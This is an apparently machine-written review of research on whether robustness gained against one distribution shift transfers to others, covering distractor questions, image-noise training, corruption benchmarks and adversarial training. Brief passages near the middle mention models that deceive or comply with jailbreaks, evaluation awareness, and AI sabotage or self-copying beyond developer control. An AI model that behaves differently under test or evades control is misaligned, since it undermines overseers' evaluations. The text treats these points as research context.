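# Does robustness to one distribution shift predict robustness to others?

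## The assumption and how it can be tested

In machine learning, a *distribution* is the pattern behind a set of examples, such as daytime photographs from one country or questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it processes later, in a test or in use. Accuracy usually falls after a shift, and researchers have devised many changes to training, data and model design (*interventions*) to limit the fall. They typically check an intervention on a few kinds of unfamiliar data. Developers who adopt it often assume that a system which now does better on one unfamiliar distribution will do better on others too. Tests of this assumption have had mixed results.

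One of the clearest failures comes from reading comprehension. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) modified test paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of about 108,000 questions whose answers all appear in an accompanying Wikipedia paragraph. They added one sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question without answering it. For example, one question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. When they added a sentence at the end about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a strong model of the time answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100.

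Jia and Liang tried to fix this by training a model called BiDAF on paragraphs containing distractors. Its score on the distractor test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed (75.8 before, 75.1 after). They then moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start and used a new set of fake answers, replacing Jeff Dean with Charles Babbage, for example. On this version, the model without the extra training scored 34.3 and the retrained model scored 39.2, a gain of about 5 points instead of almost 36. They suspected that the retrained model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

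### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a model "more robust" after such training could mean several things, and people often run them together.

The weakest version of the assumption is that, among many models, those that score higher on shift A also score higher on shift B. This is often true, because larger and better-trained models do better at nearly everything. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi et al., 2025) treats a correlation that comes from this common factor as trivial. The correlation also doesn't show whether changing a model to improve its score on A would improve its score on B.

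Strictly, the assumption is that an intervention that raises a model's score on shift A also raises its score on shift B. Researchers can test this by comparing the same model with and without the intervention, as Jia and Liang did, and looking for *transfer*, a gain on a shift that the intervention did not target.

A stronger claim is that the gain on B is also larger than better ordinary accuracy would explain. Some interventions improve a model's accuracy across the board, including on A and B. This is useful, but it does not show that the model has become better at handling distribution shifts in particular.

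*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for transfer. It compared 26 methods on eight image datasets, in more than 100,000 runs. The training data contained a misleading correlation, had too few examples of some kind, or had none of that kind. A method that helped with one of these shifts tended to help with the others, even when it was designed for only one. This supports the assumption. But the methods that did best overall were augmentations, which alter the training images, for example by randomly changing colour or contrast, and these also raised accuracy when there was no shift. Some of the consistency may therefore come from better accuracy in general rather than from robustness to shifts.

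Augmentation also helped less consistently than the overall result suggests. On datasets where Jeon and colleagues had constructed the shifts, it averaged 69.8%, against 62.4% for the same standard network without it. On three datasets with shifts that arose in the field (wildlife cameras, satellite images and tumour slides), it did slightly worse, averaging 51.2% against 53.9%. Augmentation did better on both kinds of shift only when the networks had first trained on a large general image collection.

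### Effective and relative robustness

Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on *in-distribution* data, meaning new examples from the same distribution as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* data come from a different distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a shift as any difference between P_tr(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs in training, and P_te(X, Y), the joint distribution in the test.

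Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed two measures that distinguish the claims. Let acc₁(f) and acc₂(f) be the accuracy of model f on the ordinary and shifted test sets. In their example, model a scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% after the shift, while model b scores 90% and 76%. Model b is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points while model a's drops by only 5, so a is in one sense more robust.

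The size of the drop is not a safe measure either. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the paths of moving objects, warns that a weak predictor "can degrade little simply because it had little to lose". A model that guesses at random loses nothing. What one needs is the shifted accuracy that a normal model with the same ordinary accuracy would reach. Taori and colleagues call this baseline β and define *effective robustness* as

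ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

To find β, they take many models that had no robustness intervention, plot their accuracies on a logit scale, ln(x / (1 − x)), and fit a line through the points. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a larger change than going from 50% to 55%. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

Their example gives only the drops in accuracy, so the baseline values here are invented. Suppose normal models with 80% ordinary accuracy reach 68% after the shift, and those with 90% reach 80%. Then ρ(a) = 75 − 68 = +7 points and ρ(b) = 76 − 80 = −4 points. With other baselines, model a still has the higher ρ as long as β rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% ordinary accuracy.

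High effective robustness can still be worthless. Suppose that some intervention turned model b into model a. Effective robustness would go up by 11 points, and the model would be worse on both test sets. This is why Taori and colleagues add *relative robustness*, which compares a model f′ that received the intervention with the model f it came from:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

In this case τ = 75 − 76 = −1 point. They say that a useful intervention should have both τ and ρ above zero, and report that few models met this standard. For the assumption itself to hold, only τ has to be positive on a second shift. For the stronger claim to hold, ρ must be positive there too.

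A weakness of effective robustness is that it depends on which data is chosen as ordinary. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but the ImageNet models did when a YFCC test set was used instead. Models look more robust when the ordinary test set comes from a different source than their training data, because they score lower on it, which reduces the score expected of them on the shifted test.

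Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies. In a similar comparison on small images, models trained on ImageNet had an apparent advantage of 3.9 points, which shrank to 0.6.

### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons not to

The best reason to expect transfer is that several failures may have one cause. Image classifiers, for example, rely heavily on texture, so disturbing texture lowers their accuracy. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that augmentations that distort texture improved accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs, real blurry photographs, and paintings, embroideries, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. On the renditions, the best combination of augmentations cut a standard network's error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%.

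They also found a limit to this. A shopfront classifier trained on North American images misclassified 27.2% of new images from the same region and 56.7% of images from France. With the same kinds of augmentation, the error rate on the French images was still between 55.4% and 59.3%. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and reducing texture bias does not address those differences.

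Broader training data is another reason, since it leaves fewer things unfamiliar, but it can also make a gain hard to interpret. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images cut one network's error on the renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram has many artistic renditions, which ImageNet's collectors deliberately left out, so the test may not have been a shift at all for that network. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead used a larger ImageNet collection, with about ten times the usual labelled data, a standard network's error fell only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

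Finally, a more capable model may do better on everything. In the same experiments, a larger network lowered error on the renditions to 58.7%, but larger networks brought no clear benefit on clothing photographs with changed zoom, viewpoint and occlusion.

The main reason to doubt transfer is that each shift may break a different feature. Yu and colleagues describe a model's inputs as a mixture of *core features*, whose link to the right answer stays fixed, and *shortcuts*, whose link to it changes with the environment. A model can rely on many shortcuts at once, and removing one may leave the others in place. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) turns this into a "Multivariate" hypothesis, that no single property of a model wholly determines its robustness. Evidence from outside image classification is similar. In *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of 44 kinds of disturbance for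 systems that learn by trial and reward, methods did not reliably work best on the shifts they were built for.

Training can even supply new shortcuts, which is what seems to have happened to the reading model. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, followed up on this with a stronger model. They put the distractor in a random place and drew the fake answers from the whole training set, so that neither the position nor the wording gave it away. The F1 scores were:

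| Extra training data | Ordinary questions | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor anywhere | Distractor first, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 42 | 41 | 40 | 42 |
| Distractors always last | 84 | 80 | 52 | 59 | 47 |
| Varied distractors | 83 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 77 |

This supports the assumption less than it seems to, because the varied training data already included distractors in every position, so most of the tests were no longer very unfamiliar. A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. A model trained with distractors only in the middle of the paragraph scored about 75 with the distractor at the end and 74 with it at the start. Its robustness transferred to new positions, perhaps because "the middle" is not a fixed place that a model can learn to skip. However, all of these tests use the same kind of distractor, an added sentence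 that imitates the question.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a second shift that played no part in training or in *model selection*, the choice among trained versions and settings. Selection is easy to get wrong. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied methods that train on several sources of images, such as photographs and paintings, and are then tested on a new one, such as sketches. Many published papers did not explain how the settings were chosen, which may have involved the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call selection on the test source "oracle" selection and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. They trained 45,900 networks under common rules and found that carefully tuned plain training did as well as the specialised methods. It also beat the best published averages on four standard datasets by 0.8 to 2 points, although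 some of that gain may come from using a larger network than most earlier work did.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also selects on ordinary validation data to keep test data from leaking into the choice, but notes that ordinary scores may not predict scores on shifted data well. As a compromise, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe leaving out each training source in turn and picking the settings that do best on the sources left out. This method relies on the assumption that robustness to one shift predicts robustness to others.

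The test also needs a control for ordinary accuracy, like ρ, and more than one target, because a single success could come from luck or from a close similarity between the two shifts. Boglioni and colleagues see no reason to expect in advance that a model that does well on one shifted test set will do well on others with different shifts.

The targets should also include both synthetic and natural shifts. A shift is *synthetic* if researchers make it by editing existing examples, as with added noise or the distractor sentences, and *natural* if it comes from newly collected, unedited data. Synthetic shifts are easy to make and precisely defined, so most interventions are tried on them first. Natural shifts are closer to what a system will encounter in use, and Taori and colleagues found that gains on synthetic image shifts often did not carry over to natural ones.

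Some recent work on language models meets most of these conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The agents tuned their methods on some benchmarks while largely preserving general capability. The improvements from the best methods carried over to a held-out benchmark, multi-turn behavioural audits and models up to 4.7 times larger. However, each agent worked on one failure at a time, so the result is better evidence that a method for reducing deception works on new tests of deception than that it also reduces compliance with jailbreaks.

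### When the conditions of use are out of reach

Developers would not need the assumption if they could test a system on data from every setting in which it will be used. Yu and colleagues point out that they rarely can, because shifts are everywhere and the test data are usually unknown beforehand. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that robustness claims should be limited to the conditions evaluated. This is sound advice for a paper, but a developer deciding whether to release a system also needs some view about the other conditions.

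The problem is acute for general-purpose AI models because people use them for almost anything. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that testing a model in every possible environment is impossible, so the company relies on proxies, and that how well these generalise to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. One complication is *evaluation awareness*, when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the reverse of what one might fear. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in use, so the ranking claim held between testing and deployment. Whether training that raises the test score also improves behaviour in use is a separate question.

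In the hardest cases, developers cannot safely test an AI under the new conditions at all. *Giving AIs safe motivations* distinguishes safe inputs, where developers can observe the AI's behaviour, from dangerous inputs, where they need it not to commit sabotage or copy itself out of their control. It suggests, among other things, studying similar shifts between kinds of safe input. How much such studies reveal about dangerous inputs depends on whether good behaviour across one shift predicts good behaviour across another.

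## Training on one kind of image noise and testing on another

Image noise is random variation in pixel values, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Researchers can add any amount of it and know exactly what they added, so it was a convenient early way to test whether robustness to one shift predicts robustness to others. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used networks that are small by today's standards.

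Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, first compared networks with people. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would score 6.25%. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on a category. In 82,880 trials with twelve kinds of distortion, people did about as well as three well-known networks on minor colour changes and better on every other distortion. The gap was small for low contrast and larger for noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, one network answered "bottle" for almost every picture.

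Next they trained networks on the distorted pictures. Each network was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, trained from scratch on a single distortion at many strengths. Every network beat the human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, the networks did slightly better than one trained on ordinary colour pictures in a few cases, and worse in others.

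The worst results came from two kinds of noise that look similar to people. *Uniform noise* adds a random amount between −w and +w to each pixel. *Salt-and-pepper noise* turns each pixel black or white with probability p. A network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

Training on more distortions did not help. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving uniform noise out of one network's training and salt-and-pepper noise out of the other's. Both networks reached high accuracy on the eight distortions they were trained on. On the noise they had not seen, they scored 11 to 14%, close to guessing, even though their training included the other, similar-looking noise. A network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

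### ImageNet-C and the case for noise training

A year later, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the field a common test called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
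- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. To score a model f on corruption c, they add up its error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c).

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Much of this improvement came from better accuracy on clean photographs, where ResNet-50's error was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much each network's error rose under corruption, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

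They discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions but allowed other distortions, including uniform noise. They assumed that robustness would carry over to other shifts, writing that progress on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions are many and varied.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, produced the best early evidence that robustness to one kind of noise transfers to others. They further trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images were clean and half had Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best σ was about 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

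Training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. Three of the benchmark's 15 corruptions are noises, including Gaussian noise itself, so the other twelve are a fairer test of transfer. The transfer was partial, with accuracy on those twelve rising from 42.3% to 47.1%, compared with a gain of about 31 points on the three noises. A general improvement in the network can't explain the gain, because accuracy on clean photographs stayed about the same (76.1% before, 75.9% after). Training on speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels and is not among the 15, raised accuracy on the same twelve by about 2 points.

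These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on it from 24% to 57%. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. The earlier experiments also cut the pictures to 30% contrast before adding noise, which made them harder to recognise. Starting from a trained network probably mattered too, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch.

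They also found that matching the training noise to the test noise reduced transfer to other corruptions. When they drew σ from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses for its own Gaussian noise, instead of using a single σ of 0.5, accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from 57–59% to 64–67%, but accuracy on the other twelve corruptions fell from 47.1% to 45.2%.

One weakness is that they picked the best σ by its ImageNet-C score, which is the "oracle" selection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject. This probably had only a small effect, since they tried only nine values.

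### Why noise training helps with blur and hurts with fog

An average over twelve corruptions hides large differences between them. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains these differences by *frequency*. One can write any picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad waves that carry large areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are narrow waves that carry edges and fine texture.

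Their explanation starts from the fact that a network can classify pictures using either high or low frequencies alone. They trained and tested one network on ImageNet pictures with only the high frequencies left, which people can hardly make out, and it scored above 50%. Another network was given only the low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, and scored above 30%.

Corruptions differ in which frequencies they disturb. To measure this, Yin and colleagues subtract the original picture X from the corrupted one C(X) and compute the share of the difference that lies in high frequencies,

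‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

where H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all of them, so noise does most of its damage to fine detail. Many blurs also remove or change fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies.

A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail, because noise makes that detail unreliable. This makes it better at handling any corruption that damages fine detail. But it also relies more on broad patterns, so it does worse when fog or a change in contrast disturbs them.

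Yin and colleagues checked this by adding one wave at a time to test pictures. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. They also trained a network without noise but with a filter in front that removed high frequencies, and it showed a similar trade-off. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies similar corruptions to small images, the filter raised accuracy from 57% to 88% on frosted-glass blur but lowered it from 82% to 69% on contrast. Adversarial training, which uses small changes designed to fool the network, also lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

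The table shows the accuracy (%) of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet corruptions before and after training on Gaussian noise, in both groups' experiments.

| Corruption | Rusak and colleagues: before | After | Yin and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 45 | 70 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 42 | 68 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 | 38 | 42 | 52 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 50 | 53 |
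| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 37 | 37 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 58 | 62 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 70 | 67 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 57 | 47 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 44 | 36 |

The starting scores differ partly because Rusak and colleagues used the benchmark's compressed image files and Yin and colleagues did not. The gains fall in much the same order in both experiments, with noise at the top and fog and contrast at the bottom, but the losses on fog and contrast nearly vanish in Rusak and colleagues' experiment. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, while Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean, which may have kept their network using some fine detail.

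An experiment by Yin and colleagues also counts against their own frequency account. They trained a network on "fog noise", which has the same frequencies as fog. If matching frequencies were enough, this should have protected the network against fog. The network did become more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 74% to 46% on the heaviest fog and from 96% to 91% on the lightest. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than low frequencies, because photographs contain so much low-frequency information.

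More varied training did better. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that a search procedure chose to raise ordinary accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast steps, because CIFAR-10-C tests those, and found that the remaining mixture raised average accuracy on that benchmark from 77% to 86%. Accuracy improved on every corruption but one, rising from 90% to 95% on fog and from 82% to 95% on contrast.

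In another experiment they trained on all the corruptions but one, at a single severity, and tested on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 57% to 85% on frosted-glass blur, whereas Geirhos and colleagues got only 11 to 14% from a similar design. The difference in severity is again a likely reason. Another is that CIFAR-10-C has several noises and several blurs, so the training data still includes corruptions similar to the one left out.

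### How alike the training and test distortions are

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to measure how closely related two kinds of image alteration are. In a small initial example, they trained some networks on pictures altered by geometric changes, such as shifting and rotating, and others on pictures altered by colour changes, then tested them all on motion blur. None had trained on motion blur, but the geometric group did much better than a network without extra training, while the colour group did no better. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look like a blur.

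To compare transformations in general, they pass pictures through a network trained in the ordinary way and record how much each transformation t moves the network's internal representation on average. Call this f(t). The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

d = min ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖,

where the minimum runs over many sampled training transformations a, and E[f(c)] is the average for the corruption. They use the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

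They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6, so networks whose training was closer to the test tended to make fewer mistakes. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

This is a problem for the rule against training on the test corruptions, because a method can follow the rule and still train on something very similar. *Solarising*, a common training transformation, puts bright pixels into a picture, and so does impulse noise. To see how much of the reported progress depended on such likeness, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a standard ResNet-50 would find the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, about as hard as the old one. The error rates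 (%) were:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in small squares) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Learned noise of Rusak and colleagues | 48.8 | 53.9 |

A small second network generates the learned noise, searching for the noise that most degrades the classifier's performance while the classifier trains against it. Training this way cut error by 9.3 points on the old benchmark and by 3.8 on the new one. The 3.8-point gain overstates the transfer because most of it came from one new corruption, a scattering of dark pixels that Mintun and colleagues consider similar to impulse noise. Error on that corruption fell from 68.6% to 35.8%. On the other nine, error fell by only about 0.6 points on average, and it rose on six of them.

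Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage. AutoAugment kept about two thirds, but its original gain was only 3 points. AugMix and DeepAugment, which use broader mixtures of changes, had larger gains and kept more than half of them. Breadth seems to help because a wider range of transformations is more likely to include one similar to the test corruption, and Mintun and colleagues found that adding dissimilar transformations did little harm.

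The new corruptions are not simply harder, because five networks whose robustness came mainly from other things, such as more data or a different architecture, did not consistently do worse on the new benchmark.

Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the training transformations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. Both sets are tiny, with 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and around ten basic transformations in several of the training methods. Machine learning researchers would not normally trust a result from so few examples without a held-out test, and Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out a set of dissimilar corruptions.

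### Stronger and weaker versions of one shift

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested whether robustness transfers between different amounts of the same distortion, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their NoisyMNIST has ten levels of Gaussian noise, with σ from 0.08 to 0.8, and their RotatedMNIST turns the digits by 10 to 80 degrees in steps of 10.

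In one set of experiments, they trained networks on clean digits plus digits at one level of shift. Training on strong noise also protected against milder noise, but the same was not true of rotation. A network trained on the strongest rotation could do worse on the mildest rotations than one trained only on upright digits. A third dataset, LowLightCIFAR10, contains small photographs made darker and grainier, as in poor light. Training at level 5 of 10 protected against milder levels, but training at level 10 lowered accuracy at mild levels and even on clean pictures.

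A plausible reason for the difference is that mild Gaussian noise damages some of what strong noise damages, so a network that can read a digit through heavy noise must use features that also survive light noise. But a digit turned by 80 degrees is a different picture from one turned by 20, so training on the first gives little practice on the second. This can't fully explain the difference, because impulse noise on MNIST gave a pattern like the low-light one.

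Transfer from mild to strong noise was poor, even with Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues trained networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 specialised methods, and picked the networks that did best at level 4. With ordinary training, a small network scored 77.8% at level 4, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. A ResNet-50 lost less accuracy, scoring 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8%.

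The ranking of methods changed as well. Among the small networks, CAD scored 94.1% at level 4 and Mixup 93.2%, but Mixup led by 84.1% to 78.7% at level 5 and by 69.2% to 58.6% at level 6. So even the weakest version of the assumption, that the model that does better on one shift will also do better on another, failed between neighbouring strengths of a single kind of noise. These are small datasets and mostly small networks, and the gaps narrowed but didn't close when the networks were larger or trained on more levels.

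Pretraining on far more data did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues took CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, and trained only a final classifying layer on clean digits. On clean digits it matched a network trained from scratch on them, but in one architecture CLIP fell behind at the mildest level of noise, where the gap grew by more than 40 points. On rotated digits CLIP was only slightly worse at mild to moderate angles and much better at large ones. The researchers suspect that Gaussian noise is very rare in CLIP's training data and rotation is more common.

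### Newer models and newer tests

If that is right, what a model was trained on matters more than whether a corruption is labelled unseen in a benchmark. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews the 2018 experiments and describes a 2021 follow-up with 52 networks and 17 unfamiliar test sets. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness, and two did better than people overall, but none came close to people on blurred images.

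*LAION-C* (2025) argues that ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on web images on unfamiliar data, because web images already include blur and compression. Scores on ImageNet-C are close to their ceiling, and they can't show whether a model handles new distortions or was trained on similar ones. *LAION-C* introduces six distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to these models, and they proved difficult for Gemini and GPT-4o. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also found that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are fairly robust to many common corruptions, and attributes this to their training data.

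Models are more robust to some distortions than to others. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranked the distortions that did the most harm to four open models, one from the Gemma 3 family and three from InternVL3.5, on a hard set of exam-style questions. At low severity, frosted-glass blur was the worst for all four. At high severity, zoom blur was the worst for the InternVL models, and enlarging a low-resolution picture was the worst for Gemma. The scores are from finished models, so they don't show whether training on one distortion would help with another.

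Two experiments from 2026 test this, and their results conflict, much as those of the first experiments did. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) further trained a transformer image classifier, a newer design than ResNet, on either blurred or noisy pictures. In tests on 1,000 new pictures, the classifier became more robust to the kind of corruption it had trained on, while its robustness to the other kind neither improved nor worsened. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

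*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) adds impulse or Gaussian noise to all training pictures in one of every five passes through the data and uses clean pictures in the other four. Rusak and colleagues also kept some training pictures clean, but did so within each batch, half of which was clean. The paper reports gains on clean, corrupted and out-of-distribution pictures, and gives the corruption results both with and without the noise categories. Its CIFAR-100 experiments use a WideResNet, a type of network from 2016.

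Developers now design around the frequency account. *FastDINOv2* (2025), a faster way to pretrain image models, treats it as established that Gaussian noise helps with high-frequency corruptions and often hurts with middle-frequency ones such as motion blur. It combines noise with a training schedule that biases the network towards high frequencies, so the two biases partly cancel. The paper still warns that middle-frequency corruptions need careful checking.

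## Defending against one kind of attack and facing another

Random noise does not depend on the network processing the picture, but an attacker can search for the change that most harms a particular network. This change can be too small for people to notice and still make a classifier answer wrongly. Researchers call the altered input an *adversarial example*. The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which a network is attacked while it trains and taught the right answers to the attacked inputs. A network trained on one kind of attack faces a distribution shift when someone uses another kind.

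Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form. Let θ be the network's parameters, x an input with correct label y, and L the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. Let S be the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. Training then looks for

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack. It starts from a random point in S and computes which way to move each pixel to raise the loss. It takes a small step that way, returns to S if the step went outside, and repeats this several times. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Each batch needs a new attack because the network changes as it trains.

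Mądry and colleagues' best networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 under the team's strongest attacks. The team also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that it always ended at a similar loss. They therefore conjectured that a network robust to this search would be robust to every attack that relies on gradients, which indicate the direction to move each pixel. That would be transfer between ways of searching the same set S, and the conjecture doesn't cover changes outside S.

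### Three ways to measure a change

Researchers usually define S by limiting the size of the change, which can be measured in several ways. The *l-infinity norm* is the largest change to any one pixel value. The *l-2 norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the *l-1 norm* is the sum of the absolute changes.

Take a picture with 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1. Altering every value by 0.01 and altering a single value by 1 give these sizes:

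| Change | l-infinity | l-2 | l-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| One value by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training with an l-infinity limit of 0.01 excludes the single large change, and training with an l-1 limit of 1 excludes the faint change to the whole picture. An l-2 limit of 1 allows both.

### Robustness to one limit, tested on others

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested 32 attacks of five types on networks that had each been trained against one type, using 100 ImageNet classes. Elastic attacks, one of the five types, warp the picture slightly instead of adding to its pixel values. Training against strong elastic attacks raised accuracy on those attacks but lowered it on all the others.

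The same researchers gave fuller figures in a longer paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They had 48 adversarially trained networks and eight attacks, including new ones that add fog, snow or a patterned noise and adjust it to mislead the network. Attacks differ in strength, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. For each attack A they therefore chose six sizes and computed

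UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, k) / Σ ATA(A, k),

where Acc is the network's accuracy at size k and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against A itself achieved at that size. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if it had trained on the attack. The last column below is the average over six attacks that played no part in training (l-1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and the patterned noise).

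| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | l-infinity score | l-2 score | Six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l-2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| l-infinity (8) and l-2 (2,400) | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

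Moderate l-infinity training tripled the score on the unseen attacks. Ordinary accuracy fell, so the gain can't come from a generally better network. The assumption held to that extent. But raising the limit from 4 to 16 raised the score on the l-infinity attack by 17 points and lowered it on the unseen attacks by about 5. A developer who tested only with l-infinity attacks, as most did at the time, would have thought the network trained at 16 was more robust.

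Training with an l-2 limit transferred best, perhaps partly because it allows both faint, spread-out changes and concentrated ones. It improved the score on every unseen attack except fog, which fits Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes networks worse at fog. Training on l-infinity and l-2 together took twice the computing power and added almost nothing. Even 50.7 is far below the best scores from direct training, which were above 80 for every attack.

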